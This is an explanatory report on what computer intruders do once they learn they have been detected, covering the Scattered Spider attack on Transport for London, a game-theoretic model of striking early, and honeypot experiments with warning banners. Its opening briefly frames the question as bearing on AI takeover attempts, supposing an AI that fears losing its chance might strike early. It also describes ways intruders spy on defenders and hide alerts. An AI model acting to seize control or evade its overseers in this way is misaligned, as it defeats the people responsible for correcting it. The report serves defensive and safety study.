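# What intruders do after they are noticed: early strikes, track-covering and destructive exits

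## How does an intruder find out that it has been noticed?

An intruder may get into a computer network with one stolen password, but it then needs hours, weeks or even months before it can encrypt a company's files, copy out its secrets or wreck its machines. Sometimes the defenders notice the intruder during that time, and sometimes the intruder finds out that they have. Some intruders then attack at once, even if they aren't ready. Others delete the evidence, destroy systems, leave, or stay and fight the defenders for control.

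Which of these happens, and what damage follows, matters a great deal for incident response, the work of investigating an intrusion, limiting it, removing the intruder and restoring systems. Defenders gain by making an attacker act early if it will then mostly fail, but if it will mostly do irreversible harm, they do better to keep quiet until they can remove it all at once. The same question arises for AI takeover attempts, in which AI systems try to gain lasting control against the wishes of the people responsible for them, because a system that expects to lose its chance might also act too soon.

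### One intrusion, from entry to payload

The 2024 attack on Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport, followed the usual order for most of its length. Two British teenagers, Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair, first obtained partial login details for TfL employees from criminal marketplaces and forums. They still needed the second factor, the code or phone prompt that backs up a password. Infosecurity Magazine quoted an officer of Britain's National Crime Agency as saying that the pair needed several attempts to get it reset.

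Once inside, an intruder secures a foothold, meaning lasting access to the network. Investigators tie Flowers and Jubair to the criminal group Scattered Spider. The group registers its own devices for the second login factor and installs remote-control software that ordinary IT departments use, according to *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), an advisory by the FBI and six other agencies. Responders at Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, often found half a dozen or more of these programs in one network, so the intruders still had access through the others if defenders discovered one.

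An ordinary employee's account gives little access, so the intruder next tries to gain more privileges. The intruder searches for administrators' passwords in documents, program code and the memory of machines, or phones the help desk and asks for a reset. Microsoft has seen members of Scattered Spider use a manager's stolen account to approve their own requests. With an administrator's rights, the intruder can spread from machine to machine and map what the victim owns. The FBI lists backups among the things the group looks for, probably because a victim with good backups has less need to pay.

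The intruder then gathers the valuable data in one place and copies it to storage outside the network, sometimes very fast, with thousands of database queries in a burst. The last step is the payload, the harmful action that the intrusion prepares for. The payload can be the theft itself or ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Microsoft reports that the group deploys ransomware soon after stealing data and often targets the hypervisor, the layer of software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. Encrypting that layer disables all the virtual computers at once and makes recovery hard.

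Flowers and Jubair took personal data from the Oyster travel card database, but Transport for London responded before they could encrypt its systems.

### What the defenders do

The defenders' work has four parts: detection, containment, eviction and recovery. Detection ends the dwell time, the period from an intruder's first access to its discovery. Detection usually begins with an alert from security software, but somebody has to act on it. Microsoft's responders describe a case in which intruders changed the settings of the victim's security software to let a known ransomware program run. The change raised alerts, but the victim did not deal with them, and the intruders then used the victim's own device-management system to send the ransomware to every machine.

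Containment means cutting the intruder off from further systems. TfL severed all remote access and disconnected its systems from the internet, measures the judge called "extreme and desperate" in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair Sentencing Remarks* (2026). Eviction means removing every foothold, which is slower and more painstaking. Defenders have to check people's accounts, remote-control programs and the identities under which software logs in. Microsoft recommends reviewing those identities one by one because the group has used them to keep its access. All 27,000 TfL employees had to reset their passwords in person at an office. Recovery covered 148 internal systems that had become unavailable and cost £29 million, according to The Record's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced to 5.5 years*.

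### What the intruder can see of this

An intruder can see most of these measures, but some are much clearer signs of detection than others. A blocked tool is weak evidence, because security software routinely stops suspicious programs on its own and the intruder cannot tell whether a person has looked at the alert. A password that stops working is more worrying, but it may have expired. A machine that drops off the network may have been disconnected by a defender, or an employee may have closed a laptop. When several accounts and machines are cut off within minutes of each other, an innocent explanation is no longer plausible.

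The automatic defence described in Microsoft's *Protecting customers from Octo Tempest attacks across multiple industries* (2025) disables the account an intruder is using and ends all its open sessions without waiting for a person to decide. (Octo Tempest is Microsoft's name for Scattered Spider.) Microsoft stresses that the victim's security staff must still investigate and make sure containment is complete. An intruder with a second foothold could therefore know it had been detected before any human defender knew.

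Other signs come from outside the victim's network. When a software maker publishes a patch, intruders who have been exploiting the flaw learn that it is about to be fixed, but not whether any particular victim has looked for them. A public report on a group's methods shows that the group itself has been noticed. Intruders read what security companies publish about them, a practice that MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, added to its widely used catalogue of intruders' techniques as *Search Threat Vendor Data* (2025). A group called UNC3886 has at times taken less than a week to replace the addresses and file signatures that a report exposed.

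The North Korean operators behind a campaign of fake job interviews signed up for security companies' own research tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Exploit Threat Intel Platforms For Phishing* reports that they registered several accounts with one such company, Validin, within hours of a blog post about related activity. Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion found in *Contagious Interview* that the operators understood how easily others could detect their servers but made only limited changes.

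The most informative sign is what the responders write and say to each other, because an intruder can learn from it what they have found, what they have missed and when they plan to act. A password that has stopped working only lets the intruder guess that somebody is suspicious.

### How Scattered Spider listens in

Scattered Spider is a loose collective of mostly young, native English speakers, active since at least 2022. In the Justice Department's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*, US prosecutors allege that Jubair and associates took part in about 120 intrusions and that victims paid more than $115 million. Arrests have since shrunk the group. Hackers using its name still claimed attacks in early 2026, but SecurityWeek knew of no new ones in the months before July. In November, a US court sentenced another member, Tyler Buchanan, to six years,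 according to Martin (2026) in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*.

The FBI and its partners say that members often search a victim's Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for discussion of the intrusion and any response to it. They also "frequently join incident remediation and response calls". To pass as colleagues, they sometimes create new user accounts in the victim's systems and back them up with fake social media profiles. Microsoft adds that they have recorded the calls and transcribed them with software, and that they have sent messages taunting and threatening the people trying to remove them.

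Members of the group also tamper with warnings, which gives them more time. Microsoft found rules in security employees' mailboxes that deleted messages from security vendors. Unit 42 found rules that forwarded such messages to the intruders, who could then read warnings that the defenders never received. It also saw the intruders clear alerts from inside the victim's security console. MITRE's *Scattered Spider* (2023) records cases in which the group deleted emails warning users of suspicious activity on their accounts.

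The intruders may have monitored the police as well. In January 2025, Jubair allegedly tricked the help desk of the US federal courts into a password reset and, with others, got into a magistrate judge's email. They searched it for "subpoena", "scattered spider" and the name of another alleged hacker, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the criminal complaint. The Record reports that they also tried to get into a second judge's account. If the allegation is true, they wanted to know whether investigators were pursuing them personally, not just whether they would lose access to one company.

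This evidence shows that some intruders watch the defenders closely, but it is unclear how common this is. The FBI's advisory uses "often" and "frequently" without giving counts, and the cases that reach Microsoft and Unit 42, which both sell security products, are probably among the worst. It is also uncertain whether the same people did all of this. Unit 42 tracks a group it calls Muddled Libra and regards "Scattered Spider" and similar names as labels for a shared toolkit and a social network that several crews have drawn from.

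Both companies therefore recommend that defenders discuss their response through channels the intruder has never had access to, such as a separate set of accounts and phones. Official advice is also to avoid tipping off the intruder, which means letting it learn that it has been detected before the defenders are ready to evict it.

### What it can do next

An intruder that knows it has company has five broad options:

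- An early strike: it launches the payload sooner than planned, because it expects to lose access.
- Track-covering: it deletes or alters logs, tools and other evidence.
- A destructive exit: it does damage beyond what its original aim required, again because it expects to lose access. Scattered Spider did this to one victim in 2025.
- Withdrawal: it leaves, for good or until the defenders relax.
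- Staying to fight: it keeps working while the defenders try to remove it, opening new footholds as they close the old ones. Unit 42 saw Muddled Libra press on in this way in the middle of evictions.

These can overlap. An intruder may well encrypt the files it can reach and then wipe the logs.

The choice depends partly on what the intruder came for. A criminal after money needs something to sell or hold to ransom, and even a half-finished encryption may bring a payment. A spy wants to collect information, usually for as long as possible, so drawing attention works against them. A saboteur wants the damage itself. Wiping a thousand computers is therefore a destructive exit for a thief but the purpose of the attack for a saboteur. Intruders do not always fit any of these three goals. Microsoft describes Scattered Spider as financially motivated, yet the judge in the TfL case found that Flowers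 and Jubair had acted mainly out of "selfish bravado". Flowers was broadcasting the hack to a small audience of fellow enthusiasts.

An intruder that gets no warning has none of these options. Police arrested Flowers at his home in September 2024 while he was inside the systems of American healthcare providers. He had threatened to lock those systems and had acknowledged in a chat that doing so might kill a patient on life support. The judge said the arrest deprived Flowers of the chance to do substantive damage.

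### How anyone can tell what the intruder knew

Anyone who claims that an intruder struck early because the defenders had noticed it must show that the intruder knew this. The best evidence is the intruder's own words, or a court record based on them.

In the TfL case, investigators recovered videos that Flowers had made during the attack, along with Telegram messages between him and Jubair. According to *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*, the Crown Prosecution Service's statement after sentencing, the pair suggested in their chats that they would "nuke access". That sounds like a plan for a destructive exit, but the prosecutors do not tie the remark to any sign that TfL had noticed them, and they concede that only the pair knew their ultimate aim. The judge sentenced them for recklessness, not intent, and called the prosecution's figure of up to £56 billion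 in potential damage "highly speculative". The judge also found that the intrusion stopped only when TfL cut its connections. Even with the videos in evidence, it is still unclear whether Flowers and Jubair saw that coming.

A reaction that comes right after a defender's move is weaker evidence that the intruder knew it had been noticed. The evidence is stronger when the gap is short and the intruder rarely does the same thing otherwise. US prosecutors allege that in July 2024, while officers were seizing a server that Jubair controlled, he moved about $8.4 million in cryptocurrency to another wallet. The officers got about $36 million, and it is hard to believe that the timing of his transfer was a coincidence. The North Korean sign-ups within hours of a blog post are also good evidence, though people who check such sites constantly will sometimes register just after a post by chance. UNC3886's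 changes within a week are weaker evidence, since a careful group might replace its addresses from time to time regardless of what anyone published.

The weakest evidence is a responder's inference from what the intruder left behind. In a case from September 2025, Unit 42 recovered a virtual machine that the intruders had set up inside the victim's network, and reported that the intruders had been unable to delete it before they lost access. The machine did survive, but that the intruders were about to delete it is inferred from their habits, though this is probably a fair inference. Logs record what happened and when, but responders have to infer why. For example, ransomware might run on a Friday night, a day after antivirus software blocked one of the intruder's tools. The logs would look the same whether the intruder had panicked and struck early or had planned all along to wait for the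 weekend, when few staff are at work.

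## Why would discovery change what an intruder does next?

An intruder that waits risks losing its access before using it. Discovery raises that risk, so it may make sense to act now for a smaller gain. Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) expresses this tradeoff as an equation for governments with secret access to a rival's computers. It adapts a model from Axelrod's *The rational timing of surprise* (1979), which dealt with double agents and other means of surprise. A government that uses a double agent to mislead an enemy will probably lose the agent, but if it waits too long, the enemy may find the agent anyway.

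### The equation

Axelrod and Iliev call any means of attack a "resource", whether it is a software flaw, a trick played on an employee or an insider. Time runs in periods. Their example of a period is a year, but a day suits an intruder that is already inside a network. In each period the owner looks at what it could gain and either uses the resource or holds it back. The resource is worth

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

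where:

- s is the stakes, meaning what the owner would gain by acting now. It knows today's stakes, but for the future it knows only how likely high and low stakes are.
- T is the threshold. The owner acts whenever the stakes reach it.
- Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period.
- G(T) is the average gain on the occasions when the owner does act.
- S is stealth, the chance that the resource will still work next period if the owner uses it now.
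- P is persistence, the chance that it will still work next period if the owner does not use it now.
- w is the discount rate. At 0.9, a gain next period counts for 90% of the same gain today.
- V is the value of having the resource, including all its future uses.

The rule for when to act follows from comparing the two choices at a single moment. Acting brings in s today and leaves the owner with something worth wSV. Holding back brings in nothing today and leaves it with something worth wPV. It should therefore act when s + wSV is at least as large as wPV, which rearranges to

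s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the price of acting: the extra risk of losing the resource, multiplied by what the resource is worth.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes of 1 to 6, set by the roll of a die. In their example, w is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. The owner does best to wait for a 4 or higher when persistence is 1, but to act on any roll when it is 0.1.

### What discovery does to the threshold

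Suppose that the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that w is 0.9, and that acting always gives the intruder away, so S is 0. The chance of reaching the threshold is then 1 − T and the average gain is (1 + T)/2. At the best threshold T equals wPV, and putting that into the equation gives V = (1 + T²)/2. The threshold therefore solves T = wP(1 + T²)/2, and the solution is

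T = [1 − √(1 − w²P²)] / (wP)

With a persistence of 0.95, the threshold is about 0.56 and the intruder acts in 44% of periods. Suppose the defenders notice the intruder, the intruder realises this, and its persistence drops to 0.2. The threshold then falls to about 0.09. The intruder now acts in 91% of periods, and its average gain when it acts falls from 0.78 to 0.55.

After discovery, an intruder has a fairly strong incentive to settle for less. The access is then worth 0.50 to an intruder that adjusts and only 0.38 to one that keeps holding out for 0.56. This result doesn't depend much on the details. An intruder has little reason to discount later gains over a single day, and with w at 1 the threshold falls even further, from 0.72 to 0.10. If the intruder expects the alarm to pass, so that surviving one more period would restore its old odds, the threshold still falls to about 0.12.

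The persistence in this calculation is the intruder's own estimate. An intruder therefore has reason to hurry whenever it believes it has been discovered, even if it has only run into a routine block. If it has been discovered but misses the signs, it has no such reason.

When P is no greater than S, using the access puts it at no more risk than leaving it idle, so the threshold is zero and any gain is enough to justify acting. A spy who reads a few emails a day through an ordinary account may be in this position. Such a spy should already be taking everything useful, and so would have little left to bring forward if discovered. In Axelrod and Iliev's die example, with persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

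### Stuxnet and three other cases

Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to four episodes, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. They argue that Stuxnet probably had low persistence because it relied on four flaws that the software makers didn't yet know about. Its stealth was good, since it sent normal readings to the control room and went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran was worth most before Iran could build a bomb. All three factors favour immediate use, which is apparently what happened.

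Axelrod and Iliev attribute the attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to Iran. It reached 30,000 workstations but had poor stealth, and the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the code suggested haste, and Axelrod and Iliev suppose that Iran wanted to show quickly that it would not take Stuxnet passively. China's everyday industrial espionage seemed to go ahead even when the stakes were modest, so they suggest that the spies expected their methods to have either low persistence or high stealth against careless targets.

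Their last case is about trade rather than computers. In 2010, while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain, China stopped exporting rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan and other countries then invested in their own supplies. China's hold over the market had high persistence and low stealth, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used it too early.

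These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because it is hard to see what would have counted against it. Where the timing fitted, the authors counted it as expected. Where the reason was unclear, they inferred persistence or stealth from the behaviour. Where the timing didn't fit, they concluded that the government had blundered. The following week, a writer on a University of Kent blog complained that the variables never get values in the case studies, but found the concepts very useful.

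According to Brookings' *Stuxnet's Secret Twin*, the Stuxnet attackers began with a far stealthier and more complex routine, and the simpler one that became famous followed years later. In *To kill a centrifuge*, an analysis of the code, Langner speculates that by then the attackers no longer much cared whether anyone detected them. If so, fear of losing access does not explain the timing of the simpler routine.

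*Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, by Paulson and Griffin, criticizes Axelrod and Iliev's model for defining the stakes too vaguely, treating tomorrow's stakes as unrelated to today's and leaving out explicit losses, such as the diplomatic harm when a victim finds a bug on its leader's phone. In Paulson and Griffin's version, an attacker with steady gains and losses should strike either immediately or never. For Stuxnet, they guessed a persistence of 0.2 and a stealth of 0.8, and immediate use came out best. Axelrod and Iliev's model would also favor immediate use with those numbers, because its threshold would be zero. When Paulson and Griffin let the gains swing widely from one period to the next, immediate use was best in only about 35% of simulated runs. However, they chose the best moment in each run with hindsight, which a real attacker lacks, so that figure overstates the case for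 waiting.

Axelrod and Iliev also don't examine how discovery changed intruders' behaviour. They note that victims frequently discovered China's spying, which continued because many targets kept weak defences. The four cases show at most that governments weigh how long an advantage will last.

### What the equation leaves out

Discovery can make an intruder strike sooner if the intruder has been waiting. Ransomware crews, for example, spend days or weeks inside a network before they encrypt anything, because they are not yet ready. Axelrod and Iliev say that criminals who exploit stolen card details face constant stakes and should use a resource "as soon and as long as possible". Discovery could not speed up a thief who followed that advice, because the thief would already have struck. Their model leaves out the time an intruder needs to prepare, since it assumes that a resource is fully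 effective from the first day.

Other models do include the time an attack takes. For example, *When to Invest in Security?*, a 2017 game-theoretic paper, compares the time the attacker needs with the time the defenders take to detect the attack and react. An intruder benefits from taking extra time only if it can still finish the attack.

The equation also leaves out what an intruder loses by being identified. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this as a game in which the victim decides whether to blame the attacker. If blame can hurt the attacker and the victim is confident enough to assign it, the attacker should attack only if it would gain more than it would lose from the blame. An attacker that blame can't hurt should always attack, and a criminal whose government won't extradite him is close to that position.

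Another omission is the option to leave. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026), a game based on the breach of the casino company MGM Resorts, lets the intruder choose between spreading through the network and aborting. Leaving can be quite valuable because an intruder that gets away may keep its tools, its servers and its access to other victims.

Finally, some intruders value destruction itself. It may satisfy a grudge, impress friends or get rid of evidence. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much extra punishment it brings. Stigler (1974) made this point about crime in general in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. If the penalty for stealing five dollars is the loss of a hand, the thief "had just as well take $5,000". An intruder that already expects the heaviest sentence, or none at all, has similarly little reason to hold back.

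### Comparing the payoffs

All of these can go into a simple comparison. Let X be what a fully successful payload is worth to the intruder, r the chance that it works if launched now, and r′ the chance that it works after one more period of preparation. Let c be the expected cost of being identified because of the attack, and k the value of what the intruder keeps by leaving. Its choices are then worth:

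- Strike now: rX − c
- Wait one period and then strike: wP(r′X − c)
- Leave: k

This assumes that an intruder which waits and loses its access ends up with nothing. The table uses invented numbers, with X at 100 throughout. As before, w is 0.9 and discovery cuts persistence from 0.95 to 0.2.

| Intruder | r, then r′ | c | Strike now | Wait, before discovery | Wait, after discovery | Leave (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
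| Thief, half ready | 0.4, 0.8 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 13 | 5 |
| Thief, barely started | 0.1, 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 17 | 4 | 5 |
| Spy | 0.4, 0.8 | 30 | 10 | 43 | 9 | 30 |
| Saboteur in wartime | 0.4, 0.8 | 0 | 40 | 68 | 14 | 5 |

Before discovery, all four intruders do best to wait. Discovery removes the value of waiting without making it more attractive to strike or leave, so each intruder takes the better of those two options. The half-ready thief and the saboteur strike early, while the spy and the thief who has barely started leave.

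If the penalty for being identified is small, the intruder strikes when r/r′, its readiness now as a fraction of its readiness next period, exceeds wP, its discounted chance of still being there. An intruder whose preparations are nearly complete gains little from another day, so it will strike at a modest threat to its access, while one that badly needs the extra day will wait despite a much bigger threat.

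Spare footholds matter for the same reason. If the half-ready thief has several other ways in, discovery of one might cut its persistence only to 0.7. Waiting is then worth 44, still more than the 30 from striking, so the thief should stay and resist removal. Fast containment instead lowers r. If the thief can reach only a few machines, an early strike may be worth less than leaving.

Whatever else an intruder chooses to do, it can also destroy data or systems, which gains it whatever the damage is worth to it, minus any extra punishment. Destruction can also defeat the intruder's original aim, since a thief can't sell files back to a victim after wiping them. A destructive exit is therefore most likely when the intruder has given up on that aim, expects little extra punishment and benefits from the damage or enjoys it. Intruders who taunt the people evicting them, as Scattered Spider has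 done, may well enjoy it.

### Calculation and nerves

These payoffs imply that behaviour should switch abruptly. The half-ready thief waits while its persistence stays above about 0.48 and strikes as soon as it falls below that. A warning that cuts persistence from 0.95 to 0.7 should therefore leave the thief waiting.

The economist Thomas Schelling reached a similar result about the fear of being struck first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Schelling found that such fears don't feed on each other if both people calculate and both know the basic chance that the other will shoot for no good reason. In his main example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise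 attack 0.5 and suffering one −0.5. If the chance of an unprovoked attack is above one half for either side, both attack at once. If it is below one half for both, fear doesn't make an attack any more likely.

If two armed people each become more likely to shoot as they grow more frightened, and each can see the other's fright, the danger builds step by step. A nervous intruder should likewise become a little more likely to act rashly with every blocked tool or expired password, well before the evidence of discovery would justify it.

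The parallel is limited because an intruder fears losing its access, and perhaps being arrested, more than a counterattack, and because defenders usually want it out whether or not it would leave quietly. The distinction still helps in interpreting evidence, since a gradual response to weak warnings would suggest nervousness, while an abrupt response to strong ones would suggest calculation.

### Thieves, spies and saboteurs

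Thieves who are discovered are likely to strike early if they are nearly ready and are losing their last foothold. The attack will probably be smaller and messier than planned, often against whatever machines they can still reach. Thieves who have only just got in are likely to leave, and those with spare footholds are likely to carry on. If thieves who have barely started strike as often as those who are nearly ready, then preparation matters less than the table implies or panic matters more. Thieves are unlikely to destroy systems while they still hope to be paid.

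A spy that has been noticed should usually leave or go quiet. Being identified hurts a spy more than a thief because it embarrasses a government, and a spy has more to protect by leaving because it may be using the same tools on dozens of other victims. Covering its tracks reduces the risk of embarrassment and protects those tools, so spies should do this as they leave, and more carefully than thieves do. The most likely exception is a spy that can reach something valuable it hasn't yet copied, which it might hurriedly take before leaving. If spies often wiped their victims' data, that would be strong evidence against this reasoning.

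How discovery changes a saboteur's next move depends on what is happening outside the network. In wartime the damage is already worth doing, so discovery should bring it forward, perhaps by days or weeks. In peacetime, a saboteur that has planted itself in a power grid in case of a future war could start that war by striking. That makes the stakes negative, which is below every threshold in the model, so it should hide or withdraw and try to get back in later. The dangerous time is between the two, when a state thinks that war is coming. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) warns that the short shelf life of cyber weapons "may force use-or-lose choices" then. Discovery during a crisis should therefore set off far more sabotage than the same discovery in a quiet year.

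## What do experiments show when intruders are told they are being watched?

Records of real break-ins are a poor guide to whether discovery changes what an intruder does. Defenders tend to catch the clumsier intruders, and they often notice an intrusion only because the damage has started. If discovered intruders are unusually destructive, the destruction may have caused the discovery. Experimenters avoid these problems by choosing at random which intruders to warn. The two groups then start out alike on average, so any difference too large to be luck comes from the warning.

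These experiments use honeypots, computers that researchers set up to be attacked so they can observe intruders. Most come from a group around the criminologist David Maimon, then at the University of Maryland, and share a design. The computer typically rejects every password until an intruder has made 150 to 200 guesses, then accepts the next one. The intruder can use the machine for 30 days while a program logs the keystrokes. The researchers randomly assign some machines to show a warning at every login and others to show none.

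In *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017) looked for restrictive deterrence, in which offenders carry on offending but limit or change what they do to avoid capture. They describe two forms. Offenders may offend less often, or they may use skills that make them harder to catch, as car thieves do when they pick a car that nobody will recognise. Track-covering is an example of the second. An early strike or a destructive exit would be the opposite of restrictive deterrence, because the intruder would do more harm, or do it sooner, as the risk of capture rose.

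### Warnings at login

The first two trials tested a legal notice that threatened civil and criminal penalties and stated that the system was monitored. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, used 86 target computers in one trial and 502 in the other. Intruders who saw the notice were no more likely to leave at once and came back about as often, but their visits were shorter. The notice shortened repeat visits less on computers with fast connections, perhaps because intruders valued those machines more.

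A later trial used a shorter, blunter message telling intruders that the system was constantly watched and everything they did on it was logged. *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015), from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, summarises the results, which cover 660 computers and 2,942 intrusions. The message made no difference to how often intruders came back. Among intruders who stayed for at least 50 seconds, those who saw it were 8% less likely to type any commands. The message may itself have influenced who stayed that long, which would make the two groups different and weakens the comparison.

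The second visits give slightly more convincing evidence that the message deters intruders. Among intruders who had typed nothing the first time, 38% of those who saw the message typed something when they returned, compared with 47% of the others. The message did not deter intruders who had already typed commands on their first visit, as 67% of those who saw it typed something when they returned, compared with 63% of the others.

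Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, studied what intruders did after breaking in, apparently on the same 502 computers as the earlier trial. The warning had no significant overall effect on whether intruders browsed the files or changed file permissions, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that grades crime-prevention programmes. Testa and colleagues found that it did hold back intruders without administrator rights, who accounted for 138 of the 553 intrusions, but not those with full control of the machine. If that difference is real, warnings are least effective against the intruders who can do the most damage.

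Howell and colleagues showed intruders on a university network in China a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or no message. They expected worried intruders to check their surroundings earlier, so they looked at the first two commands in each of 478 attacks. In every group, between 66% and 70% of intruders made such a check. Of 36 comparisons with the unwarned group, one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. An earlier analysis of the same data by Jones found that the moral appeal reduced the number of commands, while both threats increased it.

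CrimeSolutions rates warning banners "Ineffective", with the small reduction in the length of visits as the one exception.

### How many of the intruders were people?

Even the shorter visits may have had nothing to do with fear. An intruder who guesses 150 passwords is probably using a program, which often carries out the rest of the visit too. The program reads the computer's replies and looks for the symbols that mark a command prompt. Mirai, a program that hijacked large numbers of home devices, reads these replies through a buffer that holds only 256 characters. A long legal notice can cause a crudely written program of this kind to fail, which ends the visit. The log would look the same if a person had read the notice and fled.

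Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, tested this by repeating the 2014 trial for a year on the same university's network, with 410 computers and 3,795 intrusions. One group of computers showed the original warning, another showed none, and a third showed mock-Latin nonsense of the same length. In the original trial, first visits had ended at more than twice the normal rate on computers with the warning. In Vetterl's trial, they ended 16% faster with the warning and 6% faster with the nonsense, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

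Over all visits, the figures were 38% for the warning and 50% for the nonsense, a difference that could again be due to chance. The original trial found 29%. The replication therefore doesn't rule out that a block of text shortens visits, but it gives no reason to think the meaning of the text matters.

Vetterl also recorded whether each intruder had opened an interactive session, in which someone could type and read replies. Only 176 of the 3,795 intrusions were interactive, and they came from 25 internet addresses. In a second trial at Cambridge, Vetterl asked everyone who logged in with a working password to type the digit 5. Out of 78,493 logins, 99 did. Vetterl then invited those 99 to fill in a survey about their motives, but only four opened it and none finished it.

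The Maryland trials probably measured mostly how programs respond to unexpected text. Vetterl points to a honeypot study published in 2011, the year Maimon's group began, in which only 153 sessions out of more than half a million connection attempts were likely to be human. Automation may still have been less common then than in later years.

### Do watched intruders hide their tracks?

The experiment in *Predictably Deterrable?* (Maimon, Testa and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing track-covering. The researchers varied how clear it was that somebody was watching. Some computers ran monitoring software, which an intruder would presumably notice only by checking what was running. Others showed the surveillance banner, had both, or had neither. The researchers counted commands that delete files, clear the command history, or stop the computer from recording it.

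Clear signs of surveillance made these commands more common. In slides on the work, Maimon gives figures for 190 computers, showing the share on which intruders used each type of command at least once:

| Signs of surveillance | Deleted files | Cleared the history | Turned off the history | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 25% | 23% | 57% |
| Software only | 44% | 11% | 12% | 51% |
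| Banner only | 72% | 30% | 15% | 72% |
| Both | 74% | 26% | 35% | 78% |

The share of computers on which intruders covered their tracks rose from 57% with neither sign to 78% with both, an increase of a bit more than a third. Maimon's slides describe track-covering as 2.67 times more likely with both signs, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If the 190 computers were split evenly, each group had about 47, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly 3% of the time.

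Most of the rise came from deleting files, which intruders might do to hide them, to tidy up after installing a program or to remove a rival's software. Clearing the history is much clearer evidence of hiding, and it barely changed (25% against 26%). More intruders turned the history off when they saw both signs, but fewer did when they saw only the banner.

Even intruders who had clear signs of detection were less likely to cover their tracks if no threat of sanctions followed. Maimon also reports a second group of 268 computers on which the banner made no difference. If that was the group without later threats, the two findings are consistent. They would also fit the idea that intruders react to the consequences they expect from being discovered, and that a notice soon has less effect if no consequences follow.

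Automated programs also make this result harder to interpret. Vetterl found history-deleting commands in 999 of the 3,795 intrusions, although hardly any of those intrusions involved a person at a keyboard. Whoever wrote the programs had decided in advance to delete the history every time. Maimon's trial assigned the banner at random, so the banner probably did cause the extra deletions, but a program may have been responding to text it could not parse.

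### "Who are you?"

A login banner appears to everyone, including employees, so it is weak evidence that anyone has noticed a particular intruder. In *Who Are You?*, a Maryland master's thesis, Smith (2017) tested something much closer to real detection. On about half of 249 computers at an Israeli university, a series of messages appeared within three minutes of the intruder's arrival. The first messages were "who are you?" and "Why are you here?", followed by the intruder's internet address and a record of the intruder's recent activity. The, series ended with a request to disconnect immediately, and none of the messages mentioned punishment.

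Smith thought intruders who saw messages saying they were being watched might do less so as to avoid further attention, or might delete files and shut down programs to disable whatever had spotted them. Over seven months and 60,449 sessions, they did neither to any great extent. Commands to delete files or stop programs averaged 1.3 per 100 sessions on computers with the messages and 1.1 on the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Downloads didn't change either. The messages didn't drive intruders away, as the computers with messages had 30,407 sessions and the others had 30,042.

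Smith analyzed the empty computers separately from those with planted files, such as fake student records. Intruders deleted files in 1.1% of sessions on empty computers with the messages and 0.8% on those without them. This small difference is the closest the trial came to showing a destructive reaction. The statistical test also treats every session as independent, even though all of them came from 1,429 internet addresses.

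The one large effect was on a command called "history", which lists what previous users have typed. Intruders used it in 8.3% of sessions with the messages and 0.3% of sessions without. Smith suggests that the messages made them curious about who was writing. But there are several reasons to doubt this:

- The effect was almost entirely confined to computers with planted files, where the command came up in 15% of warned sessions. On empty computers with the same messages, it came up in 0.6%. Real curiosity about the sender should have appeared on both.
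- Counting only the first session from each address, the command appeared in about four of 335 sessions with the messages and two of 1,094 without. A few addresses that returned again and again probably produced most of the difference.
- Smith writes elsewhere that no command appeared more than 200 times in the whole experiment, which is impossible if this one appeared in 8% of 30,000 sessions.
- With an extra option, the same command erases the history. Maimon's slides count it as track-covering, while Smith counts it as reconnaissance.

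Smith's trial is fairly good evidence that telling intruders they have been detected does not set off widespread destruction on machines like these. It is much weaker evidence about human intruders. If people were as rare in Smith's data as in Vetterl's Cambridge trial, they accounted for only about 40 of the sessions with messages, and several could have panicked without visibly changing the totals.

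### An administrator in the room

Intruders reacted far more strongly when they could see that an administrator was logged in. In another of the Maryland trials, 251 computers appeared to have different users present. Maimon's slides give the average number of intrusions per computer:

| Users who appeared to be logged in | Intrusions per computer |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.5 |
| One ordinary user | 23.8 |
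| One administrator | 4.3 |
| Ten ordinary users | 26.7 |
| Nine ordinary users and one administrator | 4.4 |

*Surveillance in Cyberspace*, a Maryland thesis on the same question, reports that an administrator's presence also shortened the intrusions. A few heavily visited computers could distort averages like these, but the pattern is consistent. One administrator cut the number of intrusions by more than three-quarters, while even ten ordinary users made no such difference.

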